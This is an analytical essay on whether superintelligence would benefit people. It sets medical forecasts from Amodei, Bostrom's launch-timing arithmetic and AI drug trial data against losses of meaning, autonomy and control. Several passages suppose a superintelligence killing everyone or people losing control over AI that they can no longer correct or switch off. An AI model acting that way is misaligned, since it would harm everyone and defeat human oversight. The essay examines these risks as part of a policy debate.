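# Would superintelligence leave people better off? Medical gains weighed against loss of meaning, autonomy and control

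## What is being weighed, and against what alternative?

Superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to persuasion to the design of better AI. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* recounted in September 2026 that the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Researchers usually distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks, and from narrow AI, which does one kind of work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. There is no agreed threshold for either AGI or superintelligence, so people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

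An AI is aligned when its aims and conduct match what people intend or would endorse, but this definition does not specify which people. A superintelligence that did exactly what one company's directors wanted would be aligned with them and possibly with nobody else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in September that companies that succeeded at alignment would have created the most intense concentration of power in human history. What people intend can also differ from what they would endorse. They might ask a system to do all their chores and wish ten years later that they had asked for something else.

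By late 2026 some of the people building these systems thought superintelligence was close or already here. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, which he had developed with the company's Claude model. The groups behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it the next day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models no longer lacked intelligence, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Elon Musk declared the same day that superintelligence had arrived. Yann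 LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that machines still cannot drive a car anywhere and in any conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported the exchange. Two months earlier the AI Futures Project had given a range of one to ten years, while Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected AI to need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. The proof is strong evidence against the view that hard mathematics was out of AI's reach, but it does much less to answer LeCun's point about the physical world. Experimentation, which Wang listed among the things models still lack, is also a large part of medical research.

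The claim of net benefit is that people would be better off with superintelligence than without it, and its supporters point to more than medicine. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), hoped that most people could live more meaningful lives than they can today, with more agency, though he added that this was not guaranteed. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* similarly argues that if every person had a superintelligence to direct, each could pursue their own interests more fully than ever before.

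The comparison covers four things. The first is health and lifespan, where the hoped-for gain is curing most diseases and slowing or reversing ageing. The worst possible loss also belongs here, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would take away all their remaining years of life. The second is meaning, which is whether people still have things to do that seem worth doing. The third is autonomy, which is whether each person runs her own life. The fourth is control, which is whether people together can still decide how their society goes, and correct or switch off the machines that help run it.

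Autonomy and control are easy to confuse, but people can have one without the other. People under a benevolent machine government might choose their work and spouses freely while having no say in how anything is governed. Or they might keep their votes and parliaments but let an AI assistant make all their daily choices, including how to vote. Wang worried about both. He wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are, and that the technology ought to give all humans more agency. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued on 30 November that human empowerment is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence outstrips people.

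### What makes a person better off

Whether the four items add up to a gain depends on what welfare is, and philosophers give three main kinds of answer. The first is that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. The second is that it goes well when the person gets what she wants, whether or not that feels pleasant. The third is that certain things, usually including knowledge, friendship, achievement and self-direction, are good for people in themselves, and that someone who lacks them is worse off even if she never misses them.

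A hypothetical woman of 140 is in perfect health. An AI chooses her meals, friends, hobbies and opinions about the news, and it chooses well. She is content but decides nothing. If welfare is pleasant experience, she is better off than almost anyone alive now. If welfare is a list of goods, she is missing an important one, self-direction, and probably achievement as well. On the preference view, her welfare depends on what she wants. If she would like to make her own decisions but has lost the ability or the opportunity, she is badly off despite her good mood. If she wants nothing different, she is fine, unless it matters that the AI that satisfies her wants also shaped them. Many people who hold the preference view think it does matter, and count only the wants a person would keep on informed reflection.

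Much of the argument about superintelligence is really this disagreement about what makes a life go well. Someone who counts only experience wants to know whether the medicine works and whether people are happy afterwards. Loss of autonomy would matter to them only if it made people miserable, which could be checked by observation. Someone whose list of goods includes autonomy can count its loss as a harm even if no one is miserable.

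### Better off than what?

Whether superintelligence would leave people better off depends on what it is compared with. The alternatives that come up repeatedly are never building it, building it later, and building only narrow AI. These comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose, using invented figures that allow for the risk of disaster, that the average person would live 60 more years if superintelligence were launched now, 40 if it were never launched, and 70 if it were launched in ten years with better safety methods. Launching now would then add 20 years compared with never launching, but lose 10 compared with waiting. So even if superintelligence would be better than the world as it is, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry to build it. Narrow AI complicates the comparison further because it might deliver some of the same cures without the same danger.

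The alternative also depends on who is choosing. Humanity as a whole could in principle decide not to build superintelligence, but a single country can only decide not to build it first. In the United States, a frequent argument against slowing down is that China would then build it first. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, responded by proposing a halt to training new frontier models and a deal with China to make the halt international, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. "Never" and "later" are real options if such a deal is possible; otherwise, each government has worse options to choose from.

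Two comparisons dominate the debate, and each assumes an alternative. Critics of rapid development, including the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell, have likened it to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has about a 17% chance of dying, and playing is foolish because he could safely decline.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison for that reason. He argues that nobody gets to go home, because everyone alive is already going to die. He instead compares our situation to that of a patient with advanced heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that gradually rises. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it works, the patient can expect many more years in better health. The disease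 stands for the ordinary toll of ageing, illness and accident, which Bostrom puts at 170,000 deaths a day. This is the status quo risk, the harm people face if nobody builds superintelligence.

Bostrom gives no source for the figure, but it comes to about 62 million deaths a year, which is in line with the usual demographic estimates. In a population of about 8 billion, that is roughly one person in 130. A heart patient with months to live faces a much higher risk, and Bostrom himself takes the average person to have about 40 years left. A surgeon would want a very good reason to perform a dangerous operation on someone with that long to live. Bostrom's reason is that the condition eventually kills everyone, and a cure might add far more than the 40 years at stake. The surgery comparison is therefore only as strong as the medical forecast behind it. It also allows for delay, as Bostrom says,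 since a patient may do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon. The comparison leaves out that a patient consents for himself, whereas this operation would be performed on everyone at once.

### The arithmetic of a risky operation

Four tools turn such comparisons into numbers, and one patient is enough to explain them.

The mortality hazard is the chance of dying per year. If the patient's hazard is a constant 20%, his life expectancy is one divided by 0.2, or 5 years. A successful operation would lower the hazard to 5% and raise his life expectancy to one divided by 0.05, or 20 years. This is a simplification, since real hazards are low in youth and climb steeply in old age, but it shows how lowering the yearly risk lengthens life.

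Now suppose the operation kills one patient in ten. Surgery then gives a 90% chance of 20 years and a 10% chance of none. Its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 18 years. Declining surgery gives 5 years, so by this measure he should have the operation.

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by how good it is, with 1 for a year in full health. If illness makes the patient's present years worth 0.5 each, his 5 years are 2.5 QALYs. If years after surgery are worth 0.9 each, his 18 expected years are 16.2 QALYs. Someone has to choose those weights, and the choice again depends on a theory of welfare. Health economists devised the QALY to compare treatments, and the contented woman who decides nothing would score close to 1 on a scale built around pain, mobility and mood.

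Discounting counts a future benefit for less than a present one, by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting. At 3% a year, a year of life 24 years from now counts about half as much as this one, and a year a century away counts about a twentieth as much. Economists discount for several reasons, but Bostrom includes only pure impatience, because his calculations already include the chance of dying before the benefit arrives and he does not want to count it twice. When the hazard is constant, we add the discount rate to it before dividing. The patient's 5 years without surgery shrink to about 4.3, and his 18 with it to about 11, so surgery is still better, but by a smaller margin. Discounting has a much larger effect on very long lives. At 3%, even an endless life is worth only about 33 present years.

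Bostrom applies the same tools to humanity and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. A surgeon can know that an operation kills one patient in ten because many patients have had it, and that rate will hold over many more. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, and if the first launch kills everyone there will be no second. The probability of catastrophe, often called P(doom), is therefore a judgement and not a frequency, though an expected-value calculation gives a precise result whatever number is used. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, gave more than 10% for the next decade. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark gave a figure well above 50%, but for the chance that people would lose control of AI within a few decades if the race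 went on unchecked.

### The parties, and where they part

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers are building towards superintelligence but have lately also asked for restraint. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November for a "speed limit" on AI development. Bostrom thinks that people alive today would often do best if developers moved quickly to AGI and then paused briefly before full deployment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would prohibit superintelligence and temporarily pause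 other advanced AI. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in September that current systems were nowhere near general human ability. Others worry more about AI's owners than about the technology itself. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, for example, says that superintelligence is not coming at all and that the danger lies in authoritarian people using the software.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested whether these camps want different things, using interviews with scientists and technologists on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and classify them as present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions, or values. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises behind each disagreement.

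On existential risk, 82% of the 9,182 pairs flatly contradicted each other. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts another 26%, both well above their share of the premises. Values accounted for 11%, which was below their share of the premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

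This evidence warrants caution because guests on one podcast do not represent the public, or even experts. Speakers also often leave their values unsaid, so the models had to infer over 40% of the value premises from the rest of the argument. In a human check of the extraction, two reviewers raised no reservation about 196 of 200 reasoning chains. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts debated face to face for months. It too traced the dispute to forecasts and causal models.

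The pattern may not hold for every gain and loss being weighed. When guests discussed AI and human relationships, the topic in the study closest to meaning, values made up a third of the disagreements, compared with a quarter of the premises. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, had evidence that her product reduced loneliness. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, did not dispute the evidence, but he doubted that relief from an artificial friend was the right benefit to measure. That part of the corpus is small, and the excess of value disagreements was not statistically significant. If the excess is real, better forecasts would do more to settle the argument over control than the one over meaning.

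## How much could medicine gain, and how fast?

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery depends on superintelligence bringing large medical gains soon enough for people alive today to use them. A treatment that adds a few weeks of life would justify very little risk, even if it arrived next year. If a treatment that adds centuries took 50 years to arrive, it would come too late for most people who are now over 40.

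### From a cause to a patient

A new drug usually starts with a guess about what causes a disease, often that some protein in the body is too active. Researchers call the protein they want the drug to act on the target. To find one, they read a large literature, analyse genetic data and test ideas on cells. More intelligence should help a lot with reading and analysis, but less with the cell experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that growing cells or waiting for a chemical reaction can take days or weeks, with no obvious way to speed it up.

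Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target, reaches the right tissue and doesn't poison the patient. AI already does part of this work. In *AI Meets IPF* (2025), the drug company Insilico Medicine reports taking an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to naming a candidate for human trials, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years.

Animal tests come next, mainly to find out which doses are harmful. They take months or more because the animals have to live with the drug for a while. An AI could choose better experiments, and a good enough laboratory model of human tissue might replace some of the animal tests. At present, many drugs that look promising in animals fail in people.

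Human trials have three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy ones, to find safe doses. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a hundred to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. An AI could find eligible patients sooner, pick better doses and do the paperwork, but a trial that has to follow patients for a year would still take at least that long. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

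A regulator then reviews the evidence, which usually takes most of a year. An AI could read the application in minutes, but officials would have to decide whether to trust its reading. The company also has to manufacture the drug. That is fairly easy for most pills but hard for treatments such as CAR-T, in which technicians remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer. Finally, someone has to pay for, ship and prescribe the drug, and the patient has to take it.

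### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei predicts that powerful AI, within five to ten years of being built, would bring about the progress in biology and medicine that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years. He has in mind a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies could order materials, direct laboratory robots and tell human assistants which experiments to run. Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but can't produce better data. Amodei replies that he means a virtual biologist that does the whole job, rather than the statistics program they are picturing.

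The forecast rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes, and the mRNA technique behind some COVID vaccines. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and that the rest of medicine would mostly follow.

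Amodei thinks a shortage of talent holds back these discoveries, because the same few people keep making them, often on small budgets, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so different copies of the AI could pursue them at the same time.

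This is a reasonable argument about discovery, though it relies on hindsight. People remember the cheap, neglected project that produced CRISPR and forget the equally cheap ones that produced nothing. Repeated success by the same people may also be partly due to their laboratories and reputations. The argument is weaker when it moves from discovery to medicine. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen stretches of DNA, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it, for inherited blood disorders, in late 2023. Making ten times as many discoveries would not by itself shorten that 11-year gap.

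Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from people (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics. In biology, he expects the first three to matter most, with human constraints becoming important later, when trials begin. He is therefore very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, which would require too many experiments to work first time. He also expects the limits to loosen. An AI might, for example, find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals.

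His list of likely results includes prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness, and reductions of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths. He expects some exceptions, such as bacteria that keep evolving resistance in hospitals and brain damage that Alzheimer's has already done. He also says that he used no rigorous method to make the list, and the cancer figure illustrates this. He argues that because cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, people are on track to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% fall would take 148 years, so AI would have to do more than speed up the current trend.

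### Trials as the bottleneck

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and trials take eight of them. If AI did the other four years' work instantly, development would still take eight years, making it only 1.5 times as fast. A more capable AI could speed it up further only by shortening the trials. To make development ten times as fast, it would have to cut them to about 14 months.

The figure of 1.5 applies to how long one drug takes, not to how many drugs arrive. If AI supplied ten times as many good candidates every year, ten times as many medicines could eventually come out, provided that there were enough patients, doctors and clinics to test them. Amodei counts on this kind of parallel progress, but with eight-year trials, only the candidates from the first two years would reach patients within ten. Long trials would also leave little chance to learn from failure. Amodei thinks a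 new therapy may need "a few tries", and three tries in a row would take 24 years with eight-year trials but three years with one-year trials.

He expects delays of only about a year per drug. He argues that trials are slow mostly because researchers have to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. The typical cancer drug adds a few months of survival and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to tell whether patients are better off. A trial of a much more effective drug would need far fewer patients. The number needed generally falls with the square of the effect, so doubling the effect cuts the number to about a quarter.

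His main example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators cleared in about nine months, though he thinks it arguably should have taken two. But these trials were unusual. So many people were catching the virus that the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers showed up within months. Governments also paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would have to wait until enough people on placebo had developed the disease, however good the drug was, so a smaller trial would not necessarily be shorter.

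Small trials also miss rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Someone with a fatal disease might reasonably ignore that risk. It would matter more for a pill that billions of healthy people took for decades to delay ageing.

Better drug candidates would also help. If half of those entering trials succeeded instead of one in ten, the same clinics would produce five times as many medicines, though each would take as long as before.

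Simulation could save the most time. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models, or even computer simulations, will predict what happens in people well enough to reduce the number of rounds of testing. Researchers would have to check those predictions against real patients before relying on them. Records of past trials would help with the types of drug that companies have already tested, but no such records exist for drugs that stop ageing.

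Changing the rules could remove delays that have nothing to do with biology. He suggests that AI might help improve the trial system or set up jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. A government could also let patients take a drug after phase 2 and gather the remaining evidence from them. At today's failure rates, many of those patients would be taking something useless or harmful, so this reform would work much better if AI had already improved the drug candidates.

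Together, these replies make a several-fold acceleration plausible for diseases in which a good drug shows its effect within weeks. They give much less reason to expect one for conditions that develop over decades, of which ageing is the slowest.

### What AI-made drugs have done so far

One of the best-documented tests is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within three or four years. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2025) reported going from target to drug candidate in roughly 18 months, then testing the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical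 Development* advises caution about the timeline because it comes from the industry.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) then gave the drug to patients in a phase 2a trial, reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The trial enrolled 71 people, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which treatment. For 12 weeks, 17 patients took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The trial mainly tested safety. The share of patients with at least one adverse event was 70.6% on placebo, 72.2% on the lowest dose and 83.3% on each of the other two.

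The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). Any rise is encouraging because the disease normally only gets worse, but the groups were tiny. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between drug and placebo at about −10 to 250 ml, a range that includes no effect. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* mistakenly describes the 98.4 ml as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, when it is the change within the 60 mg group.

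The trial also produced warning signs. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo, and the quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive. However, Xu and colleagues reported that treatment-related serious events were rare and about equally common in every group.

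Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial, which is to follow 320 people in China for 52 weeks. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects final approval three to four years after phase 3 starts if conditions are favourable. That is longer than the one to two and a half years that AI saved in designing the drug candidate, by the company's own comparison.

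Zasocitinib, a daily pill that treats but does not cure the chronic disease psoriasis, has gone further. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* (2026) reported that it completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients after 16 weeks, over two and a half times the rate for the rival drug Sotyktu. Both drugs block the same protein, TYK2, so AI helped with the molecule but not with finding a new cause of the disease. Takeda, the Japanese company that makes zasocitinib, has results from nearly 3,000 patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration is due to decide on approval in the first quarter of 2027. In 2025, AJMC reported that no AI-discovered therapy had made it through phase 3. Zasocitinib now has, if a molecule designed with AI counts as AI-discovered.

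Other AI-assisted drugs have failed in trials, as conventional drugs often do. In 2023 BEN-2293, an eczema treatment from the British company BenevolentAI, did no better than placebo against itching and inflammation. In 2025 the American company Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early hints of benefit. AJMC reported that AI-discovered drugs have generally failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs. A wrong guess about the cause of a disease tends to show up in phase 2. So far, AI seems to have sped up the design of molecules more than it has improved the choice of biological targets.

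No AI-discovered or AI-designed drug has yet cured a disease. The AI tools used to develop rentosertib are far from superintelligence, so we can't tell from their record what a much more capable system would do. A better system might choose better targets, but it would still have to wait for the 52-week trial to finish.

### Why curing cancer adds about three years

An adult's risk of dying in a given year roughly doubles every eight years, so people who escape one disease are soon at high risk from the others. A man cured of cancer at 80 still has the heart, lungs and brain of an 80-year-old. If a cure removed a fifth of all deaths at every age, roughly cancer's share in the United States, each person's risk would drop to what it had been about two and a half years earlier. When demographers recalculate American life tables without cancer deaths, life expectancy rises by about three years.

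The difference between curing diseases and slowing ageing is easier to see in a simplified population where the annual risk of death is 0.07% at age 30 and doubles every eight years after that.

| What changes from age 30 | Age by which half have died | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82 | – |
| A fifth of deaths disappear at every age | 84 | 3 |
| Half of deaths disappear at every age | 89 | 8 |
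| Nine in ten deaths disappear at every age | 108 | 26 |
| The hazard doubles every 16 years instead of every eight | 117 | 36 |
| The hazard never rises | 1,020 | 939 |

Halving the speed of ageing would add more years of life than cutting death rates at every age by nine-tenths, which would itself exceed anything medicine has achieved. Medicine can also improve the years people already have. If preventing Alzheimer's let someone live five years in full health that she would otherwise have rated at 0.4 of a healthy year each, she would gain 3 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) without living any longer.

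Amodei expects lifespans to double to about 150. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so he calls another doubling "on trend". But as he acknowledges, much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. A child who survives measles may gain 70 years or more. Rich countries now have few such deaths left to prevent, so a second doubling would have to come almost entirely from slowing ageing, which medicine has not yet done. He replies that smooth trends usually have very different components. That is a reason not to rule out a second doubling, but little reason to expect one within ten years.

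Bostrom goes much further. He supposes that rejuvenation would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person aged 20 to 25 in a rich country, which he puts at 0.05% to 0.08% a year. Life expectancy would be about 1,400 years at 0.07% (1 ÷ 0.0007), 1,250 years at 0.08% and 2,000 years at 0.05%. Some very long lives raise these averages. At 0.07%, half of people would die within about 990 years, and deaths in a world of 8 billion people would fall from 170,000 a day to about 15,000.

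Most deaths at age 20 come from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might reduce those deaths too. His arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a treatment that keeps human bodies at the biological age of 20 for 14 centuries. He also considers a case in which ageing goes untreated, where he assumes a gain of only 20 years. How much risk the medical gains could justify depends heavily on which forecast is closer to the truth. Some people also doubt that a life of 1,400 years would be worth having.

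Ageing research so far offers hints that the process can be changed. Amodei mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that a human can. The rats are better evidence, but researchers can follow a rat for its whole life in about three years, while observing the same effect directly in people would take most of a century.

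Researchers therefore want a biomarker, a measurement they can take now that predicts how long someone will live. *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) describes one attempt. The company and its collaborators ran blood-protein data from 42 patients in the 12-week rentosertib trial through six ageing clocks, which are models that estimate biological age. All six gave lower ages for patients on the drug. Because the clocks all used the same patients, their agreement is much weaker evidence than six independent confirmations. The patients also had a serious lung disease, and proteins that rise with age may have fallen simply because the drug reduced inflammation. Nobody yet knows whether a lower reading means a longer life.

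Amodei thinks the most important thing still missing may be a reliable biomarker, one that stays accurate even when researchers design drugs to improve it. He admits that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know it by then. He also raises the possibility of "escape velocity", in which medicine adds years to people's lives faster than they use them up, so that each improvement keeps them alive until the next. He sees no guarantee that biology allows this.

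### Solving the problem and reaching the patient

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, argues that superintelligence probably could not deliver benefits on this scale. It treats intelligence as a collection of different abilities, so an AI could be skilled with language, for example, without being scientifically creative. According to the chapter, an AI with every ability at its maximum might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late. A more limited system is more likely, but it might lack the ability that the problem required. The chapter concludes that failure is much more likely than success.

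The conclusion is too strong for the argument. If there is no good evidence that superintelligence would work, its chances are unknown rather than low. A system could also be very good at biology without being as good as possible at everything else. The chapter's complaint that enthusiasts rarely explain how intelligence would produce solutions is more convincing. Amodei does try to explain this, which makes his forecast easier to criticise than most.

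The chapter's main example is climate change, which is hard partly because billions of people and many governments would have to act against their short-term interests. Curing a disease takes much less cooperation. A patient with scarred lungs will gladly take a pill that works, and governments don't have to agree on a treaty first. Getting the pill to everyone who needs it is more like the climate problem, because it takes broader cooperation.

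HIV is the clearest case of an effective treatment taking years to reach most of the people who needed it. In 1996 doctors in rich countries began treating patients with combinations of drugs that turned a fatal infection into a manageable one. The drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, which almost no one in the countries with the most cases could afford. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year, but the World Health Organization estimated at the end of 2003 that only about 400,000 of the 6 million people in poorer countries who urgently needed treatment were getting it. Millions of people died of AIDS in the seven years after the treatment was introduced.

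Amodei writes that medical innovations have an unusually strong record of reaching people, but that fully eradicating infectious disease would depend on poverty and inequality. Superintelligence might improve access by finding cheaper ways to make drugs or by making poor countries much richer. Companies would still set prices, and governments would still decide whose treatment to pay for. Average life expectancy could rise greatly even if many people gained nothing. If half the world got Bostrom's 1,400 years and the other half kept the 40 they can expect now, average remaining life expectancy would be 720 years.

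## How high a risk of death would the medical gains justify?

Suppose the most hopeful medical forecast is right and superintelligence would stop people from ageing. Bostrom begins with the simplest choice, between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. On his figures, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, but the launch might kill everyone at once.

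### Now or never

If the probability of catastrophe is x, launching gives each person an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than a guaranteed 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At exactly 97%, the average is 42 years, but there is a 97% chance that nobody lives past launch day.

Bostrom also allows for life becoming better or worse. He writes m0 for the mortality hazard before launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5% a year, and m1 for the hazard after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400 or about 0.07% a year. The quality of life is q0 before launch and q1 after it. A person can then expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years without superintelligence and q1/m1 with it. Launching is the better bet if

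x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life after launch were twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. If it were ten times as good, the threshold would rise to 99.7%. Quality makes little difference because the longer lifespan has already pushed the threshold close to 100%.

The acceptable risk could be anything from 7% to 97%, depending on how much the medicine lengthens and improves life. If superintelligence cured diseases without slowing ageing, and so added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. Doubling the quality of life as well would raise it to 67%. The same formula gives about 7% for a gain of three years, roughly what curing cancer would add.

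### Now or later

Safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom supposes that it lowers the catastrophe probability by a fixed proportion each year. At 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. He writes p0 for the initial risk and treats the fall as continuous, so the risk after t years is p0 × e^(−rt), where r is −ln(1 − 0.10), or about 0.105. Meanwhile people go on dying at the old rate, m0. The number of years a person can expect if the launch happens at time t is

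E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1

The first term is the number of years she lives before the launch. The second is her chance of being alive at the launch, times her chance of surviving it, times the 1,400 years that follow.

We can find the best moment by asking what a little more waiting would gain and lose. Call the current risk p. For each year of waiting, a person gains a year of ordinary life, and the risk falls by about r × p, which is worth r × p × 1,400 years to her. Against that, she has a chance m0 of dying before the launch and losing the (1 − p) × 1,400 years she could have expected from it. At the best moment the gain and the loss are equal:

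1 + r·p/m1 = m0·(1 − p)/m1

Multiplying both sides by m1 and solving for p gives

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

People should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once it falls to it. With safety progress of 10% a year, the level is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%. At that point, another year of waiting would gain and lose the same amount of expected life, about 28.5 years.

The initial risk doesn't appear in the rule, so it affects only how long people should wait. The risk takes about 9.4 years to fall to 19% if it starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%. An initial risk of 5% is already below 19%, so people should launch at once.

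In this model, about 21% of the people now alive would die during the 9.4-year wait. The survivors would then face the 19% risk at launch. A person would therefore have a 64% chance of reaching the long life, compared with 50% with an immediate launch.

The best choice depends heavily on how fast safety improves. The waits below are Bostrom's, and the launch risks follow from his rule.

| Safety progress per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if initial risk is 20% | Wait if it is 50% | Wait if it is 80% |
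|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research moves quickly, a short wait removes most of the danger. If it barely moves, the model favours launching at a frightening level of risk, because people would die of old age before the odds improved much. Long waits make sense only in between, or when the initial risk is very high. (The forum version of Bostrom's table also prints 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year. His formula gives 31.4.)

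### The death rate in the model is too high

Bostrom gets his hazard of 2.5% a year by dividing one by 40 years. In a world of 8 billion people, that rate would mean 200 million deaths a year, or about 550,000 a day. The real number, which he also quotes, is 170,000 a day. The figures differ because a constant hazard spreads deaths evenly over the years ahead, whereas most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

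This doesn't affect the now-or-never comparison, which uses only the 40-year average. But it matters a lot for timing, because the only harm from waiting is that people die in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 580 million people would die in 9.4 years, or 7% of the population instead of 21%.

Bostrom doesn't make this correction. Putting the real death rate of one in 130 a year into his rule lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 19% to about 6%. The best wait becomes about 20 years instead of 9.4 if the risk starts at 50%, and about 11 years instead of eight months if it starts at 20%. People now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged during the wait, which shortens these figures. If their death rate had reached 1% a year by then, the waits would be about 17 and nine years.

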